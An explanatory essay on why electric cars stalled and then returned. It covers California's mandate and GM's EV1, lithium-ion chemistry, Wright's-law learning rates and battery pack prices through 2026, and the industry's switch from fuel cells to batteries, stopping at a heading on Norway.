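South Africa's experience suggests that the Americans lacked more than persistence. The embargo covered South Africa too, and political isolation prolonged its oil shortage. From about 1977, a state research council there worked for some fifteen years on a car battery made from sodium and metal chlorides, which was related to Ford's. The council passed the technology to the mining company Anglo American in 1986, and Daimler-Benz tested the batteries in vehicles. Industry showed little interest, and the council left the field in 1992. South Africa's budget was small, so this doesn't prove that a long American programme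 would have failed.

### The search for a super battery

Eisler argues that battery research moved slowly partly because university and government laboratories judged new batteries by their energy (how much they store) and power (how fast they deliver it), rather than by their safety and durability. A laboratory can quickly demonstrate a gain in energy or power, which helps it impress funders. Safety and durability take much longer to demonstrate, and they depend on the whole battery rather than on a single material.

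In 1976 Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at Exxon, built a rechargeable battery that moved lithium ions in and out of titanium disulphide. Exxon was interested because carmakers might be forced to go electric. Whittingham concentrated on one electrode and used metallic lithium for the other as a stopgap. After repeated charging, the lithium grew spikes that reached across the battery and short-circuited it, often setting it on fire. Johan Coetzer, who worked on the South African battery, complained in 1986 that researchers often judged batteries by energy and power alone, even though many were too expensive or unsafe to use.

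David Kirsch, who thought Edison's promises had hurt the electric car in 1901, suggested in 2000 that carmakers later promised a future super battery so that they could put off building electric cars indefinitely. In Eisler's account, they did this by treating the gasoline car as the standard, so that an electric car had to match its range and convenience and got little credit for being quiet and clean.

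The federal government's 1993 hybrid programme made the same mistake by requiring a hybrid that could also drive long distances on electricity alone. Such a car needed a battery nearly as capable as the one American carmakers said nobody could develop quickly. The French firm chosen to supply lithium batteries found that its cells became unstable with age, and some burned. Toyota designed the Prius to work with a much less capable battery and had the car on sale in 1997.

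Eisler's explanation fits the hybrid programme better than it fits electric cars in general. The CitiCar's makers settled for an ordinary battery, and very few people wanted the car. The lithium-ion batteries that eventually worked also came out of the research into high-energy materials that he criticises. They worked only after another company paired Whittingham's general approach with safer materials, for use in portable electronics.

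### California's mandate

California made the strongest attempt to force electric cars back onto the market. By the late 1980s its air was still bad despite two decades of cleaner engines, and the federal government was threatening to withhold highway money. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, required the largest carmakers to sell a rising share of *zero-emission vehicles*, which produce no exhaust. The rule did not require a particular technology, but at the time only battery electric cars could meet it.

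Regulators had some reason to think carmakers could meet the zero-emission vehicle mandate. In January 1990, General Motors showed an electric two-seater called the Impact at the Los Angeles auto show, and its chairman, Roger Smith, said the car could be produced. The Impact grew out of a solar-powered car that had won a race across Australia in 1987. Historians often treat the Impact as the immediate cause of the mandate. Eisler (2021), in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*, notes that two scholars dispute this, but a former official recalled that the regulator's staff were invited to see the prototype in 1989, while still drafting the rules.

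The mandate lost most of its force before the first deadline for the full quota.

| Date | What carmakers had to do |
|---|---|
| September 1990 | Make 2% of their California sales zero-emission in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% from 2003 |
| Early 1996 | Nothing by quota before 2003, but build 1,800 zero-emission vehicles in total from 1998 to 2000, meet stricter exhaust limits and continue research |
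| 1998 to 2001 | Meet the 10% quota, with hybrids, fuel cell cars and very clean gasoline cars counting towards much of it |
| 2002 | Nothing for the time being, because a federal judge blocked the quota after carmakers sued |
| 2003 | Meet a revised quota, with the option of building a few hundred fuel cell cars instead of battery electric ones |

The 1996 cut was the largest. The original rule applied to seven companies, each selling at least 35,000 vehicles a year. Even if each had sold only that minimum, together they would have had to build 4,900 electric cars in 1998 alone. The agreement let them build only 1,800 over three years instead.

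### The EV1

General Motors turned the Impact into the EV1 and began leasing it in late 1996, at first in southern California and Arizona. It built 1,117 of them, most with lead-acid batteries and a few hundred with *nickel-metal hydride* batteries, which stored about twice as much energy for their weight. The lead-acid cars went roughly 60 to 100 miles on a charge and the others 100 to 140. Drivers could only lease the car, and about 800 did. Production ended in 2000. From 2003 General Motors took the cars back as the leases ran out, refused drivers' offers to buy them, and crushed most. A few went to museums and universities.

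Many people concluded that General Motors had killed a good car. Eisler found support for this in the private papers of Robert Stempel, who ran the company until the board removed him in 1992, and of Stanford Ovshinsky, whose company Ovonic owned the main patents on nickel-metal hydride batteries. In January 1994, an Impact with an Ovonic battery drove more than 200 miles on one charge. In February, Kenneth Baker, who ran the Impact project, presented his colleagues with a plan to contain it. Under the plan, General Motors would use the Impact to test hybrids and later fuel cells, and would redefine the zero-emission vehicle so that it didn't have to be a battery electric car.

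General Motors also formed a joint company with Ovonic, taking a 60% share and control of manufacturing. Ovonic had to cut the battery's cost largely by itself before production could start. Eisler thinks General Motors wanted a small number of sophisticated, expensive cars that would convince regulators the mandate was unworkable. In 2000, General Motors sold its share of the joint company to the oil company Texaco.

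The same papers contain good evidence that the batteries were inadequate. When the joint venture began, Ovonic was charging about $6,000 per kilowatt-hour for prototypes, or $180,000 for a 30 kilowatt-hour pack. The target was $150 per kilowatt-hour. By mid-1995 General Motors doubted that the first production batteries could get down to $500. Even at that price, a pack would have cost $15,000, when an average new car cost around $20,000. The 200-mile drive had taken place in a cool, dry Arizona winter. The batteries overheated in warm weather and slowly lost their charge when the car stood unused.

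Lead-acid batteries were cheaper but wore out quickly. At the hearings in 1990, Andrew Wortman, a battery expert, cited a federal study that found drivers would need a new pack every 15 months, at $3,000 to $4,000 each. For someone driving 10,000 miles a year, the battery alone would cost 24 to 32 cents a mile, when gasoline cost about 5 or 6 cents. Electric cab owners had faced much the same problem in 1899.

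Batteries were also hard to manufacture reliably. Engineers connected the cells of a battery pack in a chain, so one bad cell could stop the whole pack. If each cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, a pack of 240 cells, the number in the first Prius, has about a 21% chance of containing at least one faulty cell. Toyota's packs kept failing suddenly during 1996. Yuichiro Fujii, a Toyota manager who helped run its joint battery company with the electronics maker Matsushita, found that metal dust and lint in Matsushita's factory often caused the failures. Toyota had this trouble even though it was eager to sell the Prius, so General Motors' reluctance cannot explain all the problems with the EV1's batteries.

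Both readings can be true, because they concern different numbers of cars. General Motors could probably have sold a few thousand electric cars a year to enthusiasts at a loss, which is roughly what the 2% quota required. Some nickel-metal hydride batteries lasted more than 100,000 miles in electric Toyota RAV4s driven by the power company Southern California Edison. But with batteries at $15,000, nobody could have sold electric cars to one buyer in ten without an enormous subsidy. Demand for the EV1 is weak evidence for either reading, because the car had only two seats and General Motors limited where people could lease it.

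Even if the batteries were not ready, carmakers' resistance helped keep them expensive. Lowering the price required large factories, and battery makers had no reason to build them for cars that carmakers didn't intend to sell in quantity. Toyota got around this by putting a small battery in the Prius, a hybrid it did intend to sell. At $500 per kilowatt-hour, a hybrid's one or two kilowatt-hours would have cost at most $1,000. The design also kept independent battery firms from earning money on replacements, because the Prius battery was supposed to last as long as the car, while an electric car might have needed several packs over its life.

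Dyerson and Pilkington (2005) argued in *Gales of creative destruction and the opportunistic incumbent* that California's rules could let new companies into the car market only if they worked with established carmakers, which owned the other assets needed to succeed there. Ovonic's experience fits this argument, since it had a battery but no car of its own. Tesla later showed that a new company could become a carmaker, although it had Toyota and Daimler as early investors and customers.

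### Six routes out of lock-in

In 1996, as California was dropping its early quotas, Cowan and Hulten asked in *Escaping Lock-in* how electric cars might return. Most earlier work had explained lock-in by feedbacks within one industry, such as the savings a carmaker gets from experience, but Cowan and Hulten drew attention to links between industries. For example, gasoline cars needed millions of starter batteries, so battery makers became very good at making them, and an electric carmaker that wanted a better battery had nobody to buy it from.

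They discussed six possible ways out: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, technological breakthroughs, changes in taste, niche markets and new scientific results. The table shows what had happened with each by 2003 and by 2026. In the table, new knowledge counts as a scientific result, and a battery good and cheap enough for an ordinary car counts as a breakthrough.

| Route | By 2003 | By 2026 |
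|---|---|---|
| Crisis in the existing technology | Partly. Smog and oil shocks hurt gasoline cars, but cleaner engines and cheaper oil relieved the pressure | Partly. Engines cannot avoid emitting carbon dioxide, but they still work well and sell |
| Regulation | Yes, but California withdrew most of its demands | Yes, although the United States has reversed much of its own |
| Technological breakthrough | No. Car batteries were still too expensive or too short-lived | Yes, with lithium-ion batteries |
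| Changes in taste | Hardly. Most buyers wanted heavier and more powerful cars | Partly. Many more people want electric cars, but the cars are also much better |
| Niche markets | Yes, but golf carts, forklifts and milk floats didn't need better batteries | Yes. Portable electronics paid for better batteries before cars could |
| New scientific results | Yes. Chemists had learned to move lithium ions in and out of solids | Yes, and manufacturers had turned the results into car batteries |

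By 2003, there had been regulation, niche markets, new science and a partial crisis, but these were not enough to bring electric cars back. A niche helps a technology when its customers pay for improvements that the main market will later need. The niches for electric vehicles failed to do this because customers such as warehouse operators wanted heavy, reliable batteries and would not pay for light ones.

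The pressures also came at different times. When gasoline was expensive in the 1970s, electric cars had only lead-acid batteries. By the time the nickel-metal hydride battery was ready for the EV1, oil was cheap and the regulator was weakening its mandate. A mandate as firm as the original one, combined with 1970s oil prices and 1990s batteries, might have produced a small but lasting market. These conditions never occurred together, so the table cannot show that a breakthrough was the only thing missing.

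Battery cost looks like the most important factor. Lam et al. estimate in a 2022 working paper that battery costs have fallen by more than 85% since 2010, and no other entry in the table changed nearly as much. Carbon Brief's *How to steer EVs towards the road of mass adoption* describes electric cars as now moving beyond early adopters. Changed tastes may explain some of this, but a large fall in the price of the most expensive part would attract new buyers even if tastes had stayed the same.

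Cowan and Hulten did not expect a rapid move away from the gasoline car. They thought regulation might create enough niche markets for electric cars to start some self-reinforcing growth, and that the electric car could then become a visible part of the market.

The paper's forecast was right for about fifteen years, and perhaps slightly generous to electric cars. Regulation did matter as the paper described, once governments kept it in place. But electric cars have since become much more than visible. The paper was right to emphasize links between industries, and such links could also weaken the gasoline car's position. The electronics industry had no stake in gasoline, and Sony had already been selling lithium-ion batteries for five years when the forecast appeared.

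## How batteries became good and cheap enough

Sony's first lithium-ion cells, which went on sale in 1991, would have made poor car batteries. They stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, little more than the nickel-metal hydride batteries in the later EV1s, and were very expensive. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) gives an average price for cylindrical cells between 1995 and 2000 of $2,140 per kilowatt-hour in 2018 dollars. An ordinary family electric car needs about 60 kilowatt-hours, so at that price its cells alone would have cost about $128,000. In 2026 a complete battery of that size, with its casing and electronics, cost around $6,200.

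### How a lithium-ion cell stores energy

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, each a thin coating on a metal foil. The negative electrode is usually graphite. The positive one is a compound of lithium, oxygen and other elements such as cobalt or nickel. A porous plastic film between them is soaked in electrolyte, a liquid that lets ions through but not electrons.

When the cell charges, the charger pulls electrons out of the positive electrode and pushes them round the circuit into the graphite. Lithium ions also leave the positive electrode, cross the liquid and slip between the graphite's layers of carbon atoms, a process chemists call *intercalation*. When the car drives, the ions go back and the electrons return through the motor. Both electrodes keep their structure, so the cell can repeat the cycle a thousand times or more. In a lead-acid battery, the plates turn into lead sulphate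 and back in every cycle, and they gradually crumble.

A cell's energy is the charge it moves multiplied by its voltage. Lithium gives up its electrons very readily, so a lithium-ion cell delivers about 3.6 volts, against 2 for lead-acid. It also needs less material. From the figures of Ziegler and colleagues for good cells of the early 2010s, we can calculate that storing one ampere-hour (the charge that a one-ampere current carries in an hour) takes about 8.3 grams of electrode material. A lead-acid cell needs about 12 grams of lead, lead dioxide and acid. The upper limits are therefore

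lithium-ion: 3.6 volts × 1 ampere-hour / 8.3 grams = about 430 watt-hours per kilogram

lead-acid: 2 volts × 1 ampere-hour / 12 grams = about 170 watt-hours per kilogram

Real cells store less than their theoretical limit because they contain parts that hold no energy. Good lithium-ion cells reach more than half of their limit. Lead-acid cells reach only about a fifth, because the plates need heavy lead grids, the acid contains water, and much of the lead never reacts. Lithium-ion's advantage over lead-acid is therefore about seven times in practice, compared with two and a half times in theory.

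| Type of cell | Volts | Watt-hours per kilogram | Weight of 60 kWh of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid | 2.0 | 30–40 | 1,500–2,000 kg |
| Nickel-metal hydride | 1.2 | 60–80 | 750–1,000 kg |
| Lithium-ion, 1991 | 3.6 | about 80 | about 750 kg |
| Best lithium-ion, 2018 | 3.6 | over 250 | under 240 kg |
| Lithium-ion with iron phosphate, 2026 | 3.2 | about 175 | about 340 kg |

The high voltage has a cost. It would break down a water-based electrolyte, so makers use organic solvents, which can burn.

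### From Exxon to the camcorder

Stanley Whittingham's cell at Exxon produced a little over 2 volts, and its metallic lithium electrode was prone to catching fire. In 1980 John Goodenough and his colleagues at Oxford found that lithium ions could also move in and out of cobalt oxide, at about 4 volts. Their material already contained lithium, so the other electrode no longer had to supply it. This allowed Akira Yoshino, a chemist at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, to replace the metallic lithium with carbon made from petroleum in 1985. His cell was much safer because it contained lithium ions but no lithium metal. The three men shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

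Exxon had wanted a battery for cars, but Sony wanted one for camcorders. Sony's experience making recording tape was useful, because coating plastic film with magnetic powder is similar to coating foil with electrode material.

Buyers of portable electronics could afford the new cells because they needed so few. At $2,140 per kilowatt-hour, the cells in a 50 watt-hour laptop battery cost about $107, and in a 5 watt-hour phone battery about $11. Someone who had just spent $2,000 on a laptop might well pay $107 to use it on a train, but a car needed as many cells as 1,200 laptops.

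Unlike forklift operators, these customers also wanted a light battery, as carmakers would later, so battery makers competed to fit more energy into cells of a standard size. The most common was a cylinder 18 millimetres wide and 65 long. Ziegler and colleagues report that the charge capacity of its positive electrode rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. They estimate that the cost of making such cells fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour over the same period. Electric cars were still rare for most of those years, so sales of phones and laptops must have funded most of the progress. Tesla's first car, the Roadster of 2008, ran on 6,831 cells of this laptop size.

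Carmakers still had work to do, because a car battery has to deliver more power than a laptop battery and last much longer. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) notes that Japanese government statistics have listed car cells separately since 2012. Until 2015, the price of those cells fell much faster than most other lithium-ion prices. The car industry seems to have adopted a well-developed cell and spent a few years learning to make its own version cheaply.

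### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published a study of how the cost of aeroplanes fell as factories built more of them. His formula, now known as Wright's law, is

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production (the total made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which cost falls each time x doubles. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

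At a 20% learning rate, a battery's cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, so after n doublings it is 0.8^n times the starting cost. For the cost to fall to a tenth, 0.8^n must equal 0.1, so n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.8), or about 10.3 doublings. Cumulative production would then be roughly 1,300 times its starting level.

A new technology can double its cumulative production more easily than an old one. Battery makers had produced very little by 1992, and by the late 2010s the energy capacity of the cells sold each year had grown about 50,000-fold. Engine makers have already built more than a billion engines and would have to build as many again to double that total. Even if engines and batteries had the same learning rate, batteries would become cheaper much faster.

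Ziegler and Trancik estimated the learning rate for batteries from 25 series of cell prices. They traced the series to their original sources where they could, corrected them for inflation, and combined the most reliable ones. They found that the price of lithium-ion cells had fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by an average of 13% a year, or 20% for each doubling of cumulative production. For cylindrical cells alone, the learning rate was 24%.

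Earlier researchers had published rates from 14 to 30%. That difference greatly changes how much the industry must produce before prices fall tenfold.

| Learning rate | Doublings for a tenfold fall | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 15.3 | about 39,000 times |
| 20% | 10.3 | about 1,300 times |
| 24% | 8.4 | about 340 times |
| 30% | 6.5 | about 90 times |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. Ziegler and Trancik used a single set of prices to calculate the rate for every period of at least seven years between 1991 and 2016, and their results covered nearly the whole range that others had published. Researchers had also treated inflation differently, and some had compared the price of cylindrical cells with the output of all cells. That mismatch alone lowers the estimate for cylindrical cells from 24% to about 22%.

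Price per kilowatt-hour also doesn't capture all of the improvement, because a kilowatt-hour is worth more to a carmaker in a light, compact cell. Ziegler and Trancik made a second estimate in which doubling the energy per litre counts as much as halving the price. This raises the learning rate for all cells to 27%. The equal weighting is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but an estimate for cars should clearly make some allowance for size.

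A good fit to Wright's law does not prove that making more batteries made them cheaper. Time and the number of patents fit battery prices about as well as production does. If production grows at a steady rate g, then cumulative production x is proportional to e^(gt), and the law implies that the price falls by a fixed percentage every year. The data would look the same if research lowered the price and the lower price then attracted more buyers.

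### What made the cells cheaper

Ziegler and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a cylindrical cell based on its materials, their prices, the share of faulty cells, and the size of the factory. They filled it in with values for the late 1990s and the early 2010s, then calculated how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost.

Packing more charge into the same space accounted for 38% of the total fall in cost, the largest share. It lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour of everything else in the cell. For example, the steel can and similar hardware cost about $105 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s. Raising the cell's charge from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours would by itself cut that to about $58, with no change in the price of the hardware. Cheaper materials for the positive electrode contributed another 18%, and lower non-material costs, such as labour and equipment, contributed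 14%.

Ziegler and colleagues then asked whether each change had come from research, practice on the factory floor or larger factories. They concluded that public and private research, mostly in chemistry and materials science, caused most of the cost reduction, and that larger factories mattered less.

Attributing a particular change to research involves judgement, although the researchers tried alternative classifications. Data for the 1990s are sparse and mostly date from close to 2000, when cells sold for about $990 per kilowatt-hour, so the steep fall in price before then remains largely unexplained. The study also ends in 2015, before factories built for electric cars produced most of the world's cells, and scale has probably mattered more since then.

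Recent price falls have had other causes too. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), a summary of the research firm's annual price survey, attributes them to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a shift to cheaper materials. Prices that fall because of excess capacity can rise again when demand catches up, as they did in 2026.

### The price of a car battery

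A car's battery pack consists of many cells plus their casing, cooling and control electronics. The table gives BloombergNEF's average pack prices across all uses, and what 60 kilowatt-hours would cost at each price. The 2010 price comes from a chart by Colin McKerracher, the firm's head of clean transport. The 2023 and 2024 prices come from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

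| Year | Price per kWh | Price of 60 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,474 | $88,400 |
| 2023 | $139 | $8,300 |
| 2024 | $115 | $6,900 |
| 2025 | $108 | $6,500 |
| 2026 | $117 | $7,000 |

The last two rows exaggerate the rise in 2026 because BloombergNEF restates old prices in current dollars. Its restated price for 2025 is $111, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), so the real increase was 5%. It was only the second increase since the survey began in 2010, and the price was still 92% below the 2010 price.

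The increase came mainly from batteries that store electricity on power grids and at sites such as data centres. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports that these became 23% more expensive, while packs for electric cars rose by only 2%, to $104 per kilowatt-hour. American tariffs and new Chinese taxes also pushed prices up. Power companies and motorists were now competing for the same cells, whereas in the 1990s electronics buyers had helped future motorists by paying for better ones.

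The battery stopped dominating the price of a car in roughly the later 2010s. In 2010 a 60 kilowatt-hour pack cost almost three times as much as an entire $30,000 car. Below $250 per kilowatt-hour, the pack costs less than half as much as that car, and at $104 it costs about a fifth as much. Carmakers can offset some of this cost because an electric car doesn't need an engine, gearbox, fuel tank or exhaust, which cost several thousand dollars.

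The price of a battery pack depends heavily on where the buyer is. Averaged over all uses, packs cost $88 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2026, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America. At those prices, 60 kilowatt-hours cost about $5,300 in China, $7,800 in Europe and $8,700 in North America.

### Iron, sodium and solid cells

Much of the recent fall in battery prices comes from a cheaper material, *lithium iron phosphate*. Cells that use it in the positive electrode don't need nickel or cobalt, which are both expensive. They store less energy per kilogram than cells with nickel, so for years most engineers thought they wouldn't suit the mass market. Shoer reports in *The coming age of sodium-ion batteries* that lithium iron phosphate cells supplied less than a fifth of the world's electric car batteries in 2020 and more than 55% in 2025.

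In 2025 iron phosphate packs cost an average of $81 per kilowatt-hour, and packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt cost $128, according to BloombergNEF. The difference is about $2,800 on a 60 kilowatt-hour battery. Iron phosphate packs cost less despite their lower energy density, whereas in the laptop years makers lowered costs by raising energy density. Once a car could go far enough, many buyers preferred a cheaper battery, even if it was somewhat heavier. Ziegler and Trancik suspected in 2020 that demand for small, light cells was slowing the fall in price, and the success of iron phosphate suggests they were right.

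Sodium-ion cells work like lithium-ion cells but use sodium, which is abundant and cheap. Joule Post's *Sodium-Ion Batteries Hit 175 Wh/kg and 10,000 Cycles* (2026) reports that the Changan Nevo A06 is the first mass-production passenger car with a sodium-ion battery. Its cells come from the Chinese company CATL, which claims 175 watt-hours per kilogram, about the same as iron phosphate cells. But in 2025 manufacturers produced less than 1% as many sodium-ion batteries as lithium-ion batteries. Sodium-ion cells in China cost $80 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, while iron phosphate cells averaged $58, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

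Shoer, who runs an energy storage company, still expects sodium to win, as the cheapest battery that is good enough. Wright's law gives his view some support. With a 20% learning rate, sodium-ion cells would fall from $80 to $58 after only about one and a half doublings of cumulative production, which happen quickly when an industry has made so little. But nobody knows yet whether sodium will have that learning rate, and iron phosphate cells will probably get cheaper in the meantime. Ziegler and colleagues warn that market forces favouring established batteries, such as lithium-ion, could lock buyers in too early, and that governments may need to act to prevent it.

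Solid-state cells replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid one. They could be safer and lighter, but they have had no visible effect on prices so far. BloombergNEF lists them among emerging technologies that should make batteries cheaper later.

### Range, lifetime, charging and price

A battery has to be good enough in several ways to replace a gasoline engine, and lithium-ion batteries did not become good enough in all of them at once.

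At first, only expensive electric cars had long range. The Roadster of 2008 could go about 240 miles on a charge and cost around $100,000. The first Nissan Leaf, which went on sale two years later for about a third of that price, could go only 73 miles. At the end of 2016 the Chevrolet Bolt, with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery, offered 238 miles for about $37,000. So by about 2017 a buyer with an average American budget could get enough range for nearly everything except long trips, and for those too if there were chargers along the way.

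A longer range also makes a battery last longer, because the total distance it can cover is roughly its range multiplied by the number of full charges it survives. An 80-mile lead-acid pack that survives 300 charges lasts 24,000 miles, while a 200-mile lithium-ion pack that survives 1,000 charges lasts 200,000 miles, more than most cars ever drive. Heat can shorten a battery's life considerably. Some early Leafs, which had no active battery cooling, lost capacity quickly in places such as Arizona. By the mid-2010s, battery life was no longer a serious obstacle for cars with good cooling, although buyers needed some years of experience to believe it.

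Slow charging has never been much of a problem for drivers who can plug in at home overnight, but it matters on long trips and to people who park on the street. Charging 70% of a 60 kilowatt-hour battery, or 42 kilowatt-hours, in ten minutes takes about 250 kilowatts, as much power as a hundred electric kettles.

The cell itself also limits charging speed. If lithium ions arrive faster than the graphite can absorb them, they build up on its surface as metal, which can again form the spikes that troubled Whittingham. Makers guard against this by giving the cell more graphite than it needs. The surplus fell from about 40% in the late 1990s to only about 7% by the early 2010s. This saved money but required more careful control of charging.

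Carmakers have announced charging times of under ten minutes, but the IEA reports that fewer than 5% of electric cars in use can charge at more than 250 kilowatts. In 2026, drivers who could not charge at home still gave up the quick refueling that every gasoline car offers.

Electric cars became competitive on price last, and only in some countries. The IEA found that 70% of the battery electric cars sold in China in 2025 cost less than the average conventional car. Many of these are small cars, which would be cheaper than average with any motor, so the figure somewhat overstates how far prices have converged. In Thailand, electric and conventional cars have cost about the same for two years. In Indonesia, electric cars were around 40% more expensive in 2025, down from over 50% a year earlier. By 2025, electric cars therefore met every requirement for a Chinese commuter with a parking space,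 but not for an Indonesian or American driver without one.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

By 2000, lithium-ion cells had been getting cheaper for nine years, and an analyst could reasonably have expected this to continue. Predicting when they would be cheap enough for cars was much harder. Suppose the analyst wanted to know when cells would fall from $990 to $200 per kilowatt-hour. The price series that Ziegler and Trancik collected fall by about 5 to 23% a year. At 23%, cells would have reached $200 in 2006, and at 5%, after 2030. Their own average of 13% gives 2011, which would have been only a few years early, since cylindrical cells averaged $260 between 2010 and 2015. But the 13% figure relies on data up to 2016, which nobody had in 2000.

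Ziegler and Trancik similarly used the price data behind earlier studies to estimate when cells would reach $75 in 2018 dollars. Simple extrapolation gave dates from 2009 to 2027. That threshold is about $95 in today's money, and cells for battery electric cars averaged $78 in 2026, so they had passed it by then at the latest. The 1990s target of $150 for a whole battery was far too ambitious for its time. Even allowing for inflation, the industry did not meet it until the later 2010s.

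Forecasts for a single year can also be wrong. In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected the average pack price to fall by 3% in 2026, to $105, according to electrive's *Bloomberg study claims battery prices will continue to fall at slower rate* (2025), but it rose by 5%. Evelina Stoikou, who leads the firm's battery research, told Kothari that supply, demand and policy can move prices in the short run but typically don't change the trend over five or ten years. She expects prices to keep falling, but more gradually. The history since 2010 supports her view of the long run, as prices also rose in 2022 but fell back within two years.

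Forecasters could also be misled by the price of car batteries. Battery packs averaged $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, when hardly any electric cars were on sale and carmakers ordered batteries in small numbers. The cylindrical cells used in laptops averaged $260 per kilowatt-hour over the next few years. Packs cost more than their cells, but only about a third more for electric cars in 2026. In 2010, someone who judged electric cars by the price of car batteries would have thought them several times further from success than someone who judged by laptop batteries.

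## How electric cars took market share from 2008 to 2026

In the early 2000s, carmakers looking for a successor to the gasoline engine worked mostly on fuel cells, not batteries. A *fuel cell car* carries compressed hydrogen, and its fuel cell combines it with oxygen from the air to make electricity and water. Drivers can refill the tank in minutes. Dugoua and Dumas (2023) report in *Global Coordination Challenges in the Transition to Clean Technology* that around 2005 most experts expected fuel cell cars to make up more than half of all vehicles, with battery electric cars limited to short trips. By 2025 battery electric cars had about 16% of world sales, and fuel cell cars had almost none.

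### Why batteries beat fuel cells

Dugoua and Dumas collected the patents of 71 carmakers, records of their suppliers, and data on what governments spent and planned. Carmakers' fuel cell patents rose quickly until 2004 and fell sharply after 2007, while their battery patents increased rapidly. Nearly all the large carmakers made this switch within five years of one another. Government research spending can't explain the switch, because it rose for fuel cells and hydrogen until 2008 but stayed flat for electricity storage.

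The choice between battery electric and fuel cell cars has been described as a *coordination game*, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Battery electric cars need battery suppliers and chargers, and fuel cell cars need hydrogen plants and filling stations. Carmakers sell worldwide and share suppliers, so none wanted to back a technology that the rest of the industry would abandon.

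An example shows how this can keep everyone on gasoline. Suppose a carmaker earns 3 from gasoline cars whatever its rivals do. If it invests in batteries, it earns 10 if the industry also chooses batteries and loses 5 if the industry chooses fuel cells. With p as the chance that the industry chooses batteries, the investment earns on average

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

This is more than 3 only if p is above 53%. If batteries and fuel cells look equally likely to win, neither is worth the investment, even though every carmaker would earn more if they all agreed on one. Good news about batteries that raises p to 60% is enough to make investing in them worthwhile.

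Electric cars benefited from the electronics industry, which had already made batteries much cheaper. The car industry, including its parts makers, accounted for nearly 35% of fuel cell patents around 2005, but never for more than about 15% of battery patents. Between 2008 and 2013, carmakers took on new suppliers that owned many battery patents. Fuel cells got no such help from other industries, and Dugoua and Dumas point out that public programmes funded fuel cells for cars but neglected other uses, such as ships and industrial machinery.

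The patents are an imperfect measure, because a carmaker could also use a better battery in a hybrid. Governments also shifted their plans to battery electric cars at about the same time, the United States, France and Germany in 2008 and the main Asian countries in 2010. Carmakers that sold more in countries with these plans filed relatively more battery patents the following year, so policy seems to have helped a little.

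Fuel cells were also less efficient than batteries, which better coordination would not have changed. Making hydrogen with electricity and turning it back into electricity in the car wastes more than half the energy, so a fuel cell car needs two to three times as much electricity per mile as a battery electric car. Dugoua and Dumas reply that carmakers and governments did not see fuel cells as inferior at the time. That is a good reason to think efficiency didn't decide the switch in 2008, but fuel cells' low efficiency probably helps explain why they have not recovered since.

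The lack of a hydrogen supply network held back fuel cell cars more than the cost of the fuel cell did. By the mid-2010s, estimates put fuel cells at about $50 per kilowatt, or $4,000 for an 80-kilowatt car, but these usually assumed mass production. No company would build half a million fuel cell cars a year for drivers who had nowhere to refuel. The first buyers of battery electric cars could at least charge them at home.

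### Tesla's sports car and Nissan's family car

Tesla, a Californian start-up, began by selling to rich customers. In *The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan*, Musk (2006) explained that new technology is expensive at first, so the company would sell a costly sports car, use the money to develop a car at about half the price, and then develop a cheaper one still. The sports car was the Roadster. According to Tesla's annual report for 2010 (*Form 10-K*), the company had delivered just over 1,500 Roadsters by the end of that year. Each cost $101,500 after a federal tax credit of $7,500.

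These sales were far too small to make batteries cheaper. Each Roadster's battery held 53 kilowatt-hours, so 1,500 Roadsters held about 80,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as the batteries in 1.6 million laptops. That was less than 1% of the laptops sold in 2010 alone. Tesla used ordinary laptop cells and learned how to cool thousands of them, keep their charge balanced and stop a fault from spreading between them. It then sold battery packs and motors to Daimler and Toyota.

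Roadster sales paid for only part of Tesla's next car, the Model S. Even at the full price of $109,000, 1,500 Roadsters would have brought in about $164 million, before subtracting the cost of building them. The US government agreed to lend Tesla up to $465 million, mostly to develop the Model S and equip a factory for it.

Tesla also earned money from its competitors, because American rules let carmakers that missed their clean-car targets buy credits from companies that had beaten theirs (Michigan Public, 2026). In the last quarter of 2012, credit sales helped raise Tesla's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) from −17% to almost 8% (Tesla, 2013). ArenaEV reports that credits still brought in about $2 billion in 2025. Carmakers presumably recovered some of this money by charging more for their gasoline cars, so buyers of those cars helped pay for Teslas.

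Nissan tried to reach ordinary families from the start. The Leaf went on sale in December 2010 for about $33,000 before the tax credit, with a battery of only 24 kilowatt-hours. At the average battery price of roughly $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 dollars, that battery would have cost about $24,000. Nissan made its own batteries and probably paid less, but it can't have earned much on the early cars, so its shareholders and American taxpayers covered much of the extra cost.

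Nissan and other carmakers spent years learning from the Leaf how ordinary drivers used, charged and wore out an electric car. The Leaf also created a supply of cheap used electric cars. A used one cost about $12,000 in the United States in 2025, according to the IEA, making it one of the cheapest electric cars available there.

### Norway's tax breaks

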